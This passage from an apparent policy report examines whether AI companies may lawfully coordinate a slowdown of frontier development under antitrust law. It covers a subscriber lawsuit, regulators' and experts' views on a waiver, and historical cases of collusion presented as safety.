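The antitrust question became public in a dispute about the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wanted the US government to mediate between the companies or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably in public the same day. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but wrote that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work.

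Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in the federal court for Northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through the exchange of 12 September, and that slowing down would make subscriptions less valuable. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs trace the coordination to a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

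The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing on restraint among themselves, which they call a "shortcut". They do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. This distinction follows the one the Supreme Court drew in the lawyers' case.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. Chief executives who publicly endorse the same idea have not necessarily promised one another anything, and the law protects their appeals to the government. If the plaintiffs do prove one, though, the companies will struggle to defend it. A slowdown would affect every customer, much like a cartel's decision to produce less, whereas a shared ban on one use would leave most customers unaffected. A ruling against the slowdown would therefore not settle whether suppliers may jointly refuse the Pentagon. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation.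 Members left the banks' climate alliance amid allegations that no court had upheld.

### What officials and experts think of a waiver

Three days after the essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would protect established companies from new rivals. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, so his remarks do not commit the agency.

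Other official reactions have been mixed. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, although Amodei had called his proposal narrow. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official was more open and wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill.

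Companies have had little official guidance since the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The agencies were working on a replacement by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, has asked them to clarify that companies may cooperate on standards and safety testing.

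*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, summarizes antitrust experts' views on whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert thought the engineers' case probably stops officials from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Another preferred direct regulation, arguing that the leading developers have shown they lack the incentive to keep people safe. The Chamber chose the experts itself and gave no count of their answers, so its summary is only a rough guide to professional opinion.

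Several experts favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. One expert stressed that the replies should be prompt. The agencies can do this, since in 2020 they promised to answer requests about Covid-19 projects within seven days. But a letter does not stop customers from suing, as the four subscribers did.

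### Arguments for and against a waiver

The case for an antitrust waiver starts with that legal risk. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation. A waiver that covered shared limits would also let companies promise one another to keep them.

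However, companies have long presented collusion as a safety measure. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, feared competition from plastic. They recruited 230 people to join the association that writes the main US electrical code and vote against approving plastic conduit at its annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers said plastic was a fire hazard, but in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to treat their campaign as protected lobbying. In 1969, the Justice Department accused US carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay introducing them, and the carmakers settled without admitting it. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could likewise save the leading companies money and protect their position. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI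 Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse".

Narrow wording does not remove this danger. In 1991 the Justice Department sued the Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for agreeing on how much financial aid to offer students they had all admitted. The universities said the agreement let them help more poor students. In 1994 Congress gave universities a limited antitrust exemption if they admitted students without regard to ability to pay. Students later sued 17 universities, alleging they had kept cooperating without meeting that condition, and most of the universities settled for hundreds of millions of dollars in total.

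The democratic objection applies mainly to a joint refusal. When Anthropic alone refused the Pentagon, officials answerable to an elected president could still buy from someone else. If every supplier refused, Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives would be much stronger. The companies could reply that Congress never approved some of the disputed uses, such as building profiles of Americans from purchased data, and could still authorise them. That reply has some merit, but it better supports asking Congress to decide than letting suppliers decide together.

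A waiver for sharing test results and warnings about dangerous models would not raise this objection, because no customer would lose access to anything. Amodei requested something close to this, but it would not have let OpenAI and Google join Anthropic's refusal. The companies would have to get a waiver for joint refusals from the same government they wanted to refuse.

Amodei has since concentrated on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposes principles for a law and describes steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier. Such a law would bind every developer without any agreement among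 them. It would govern how companies build and test their models, but not what a military customer may do with them.
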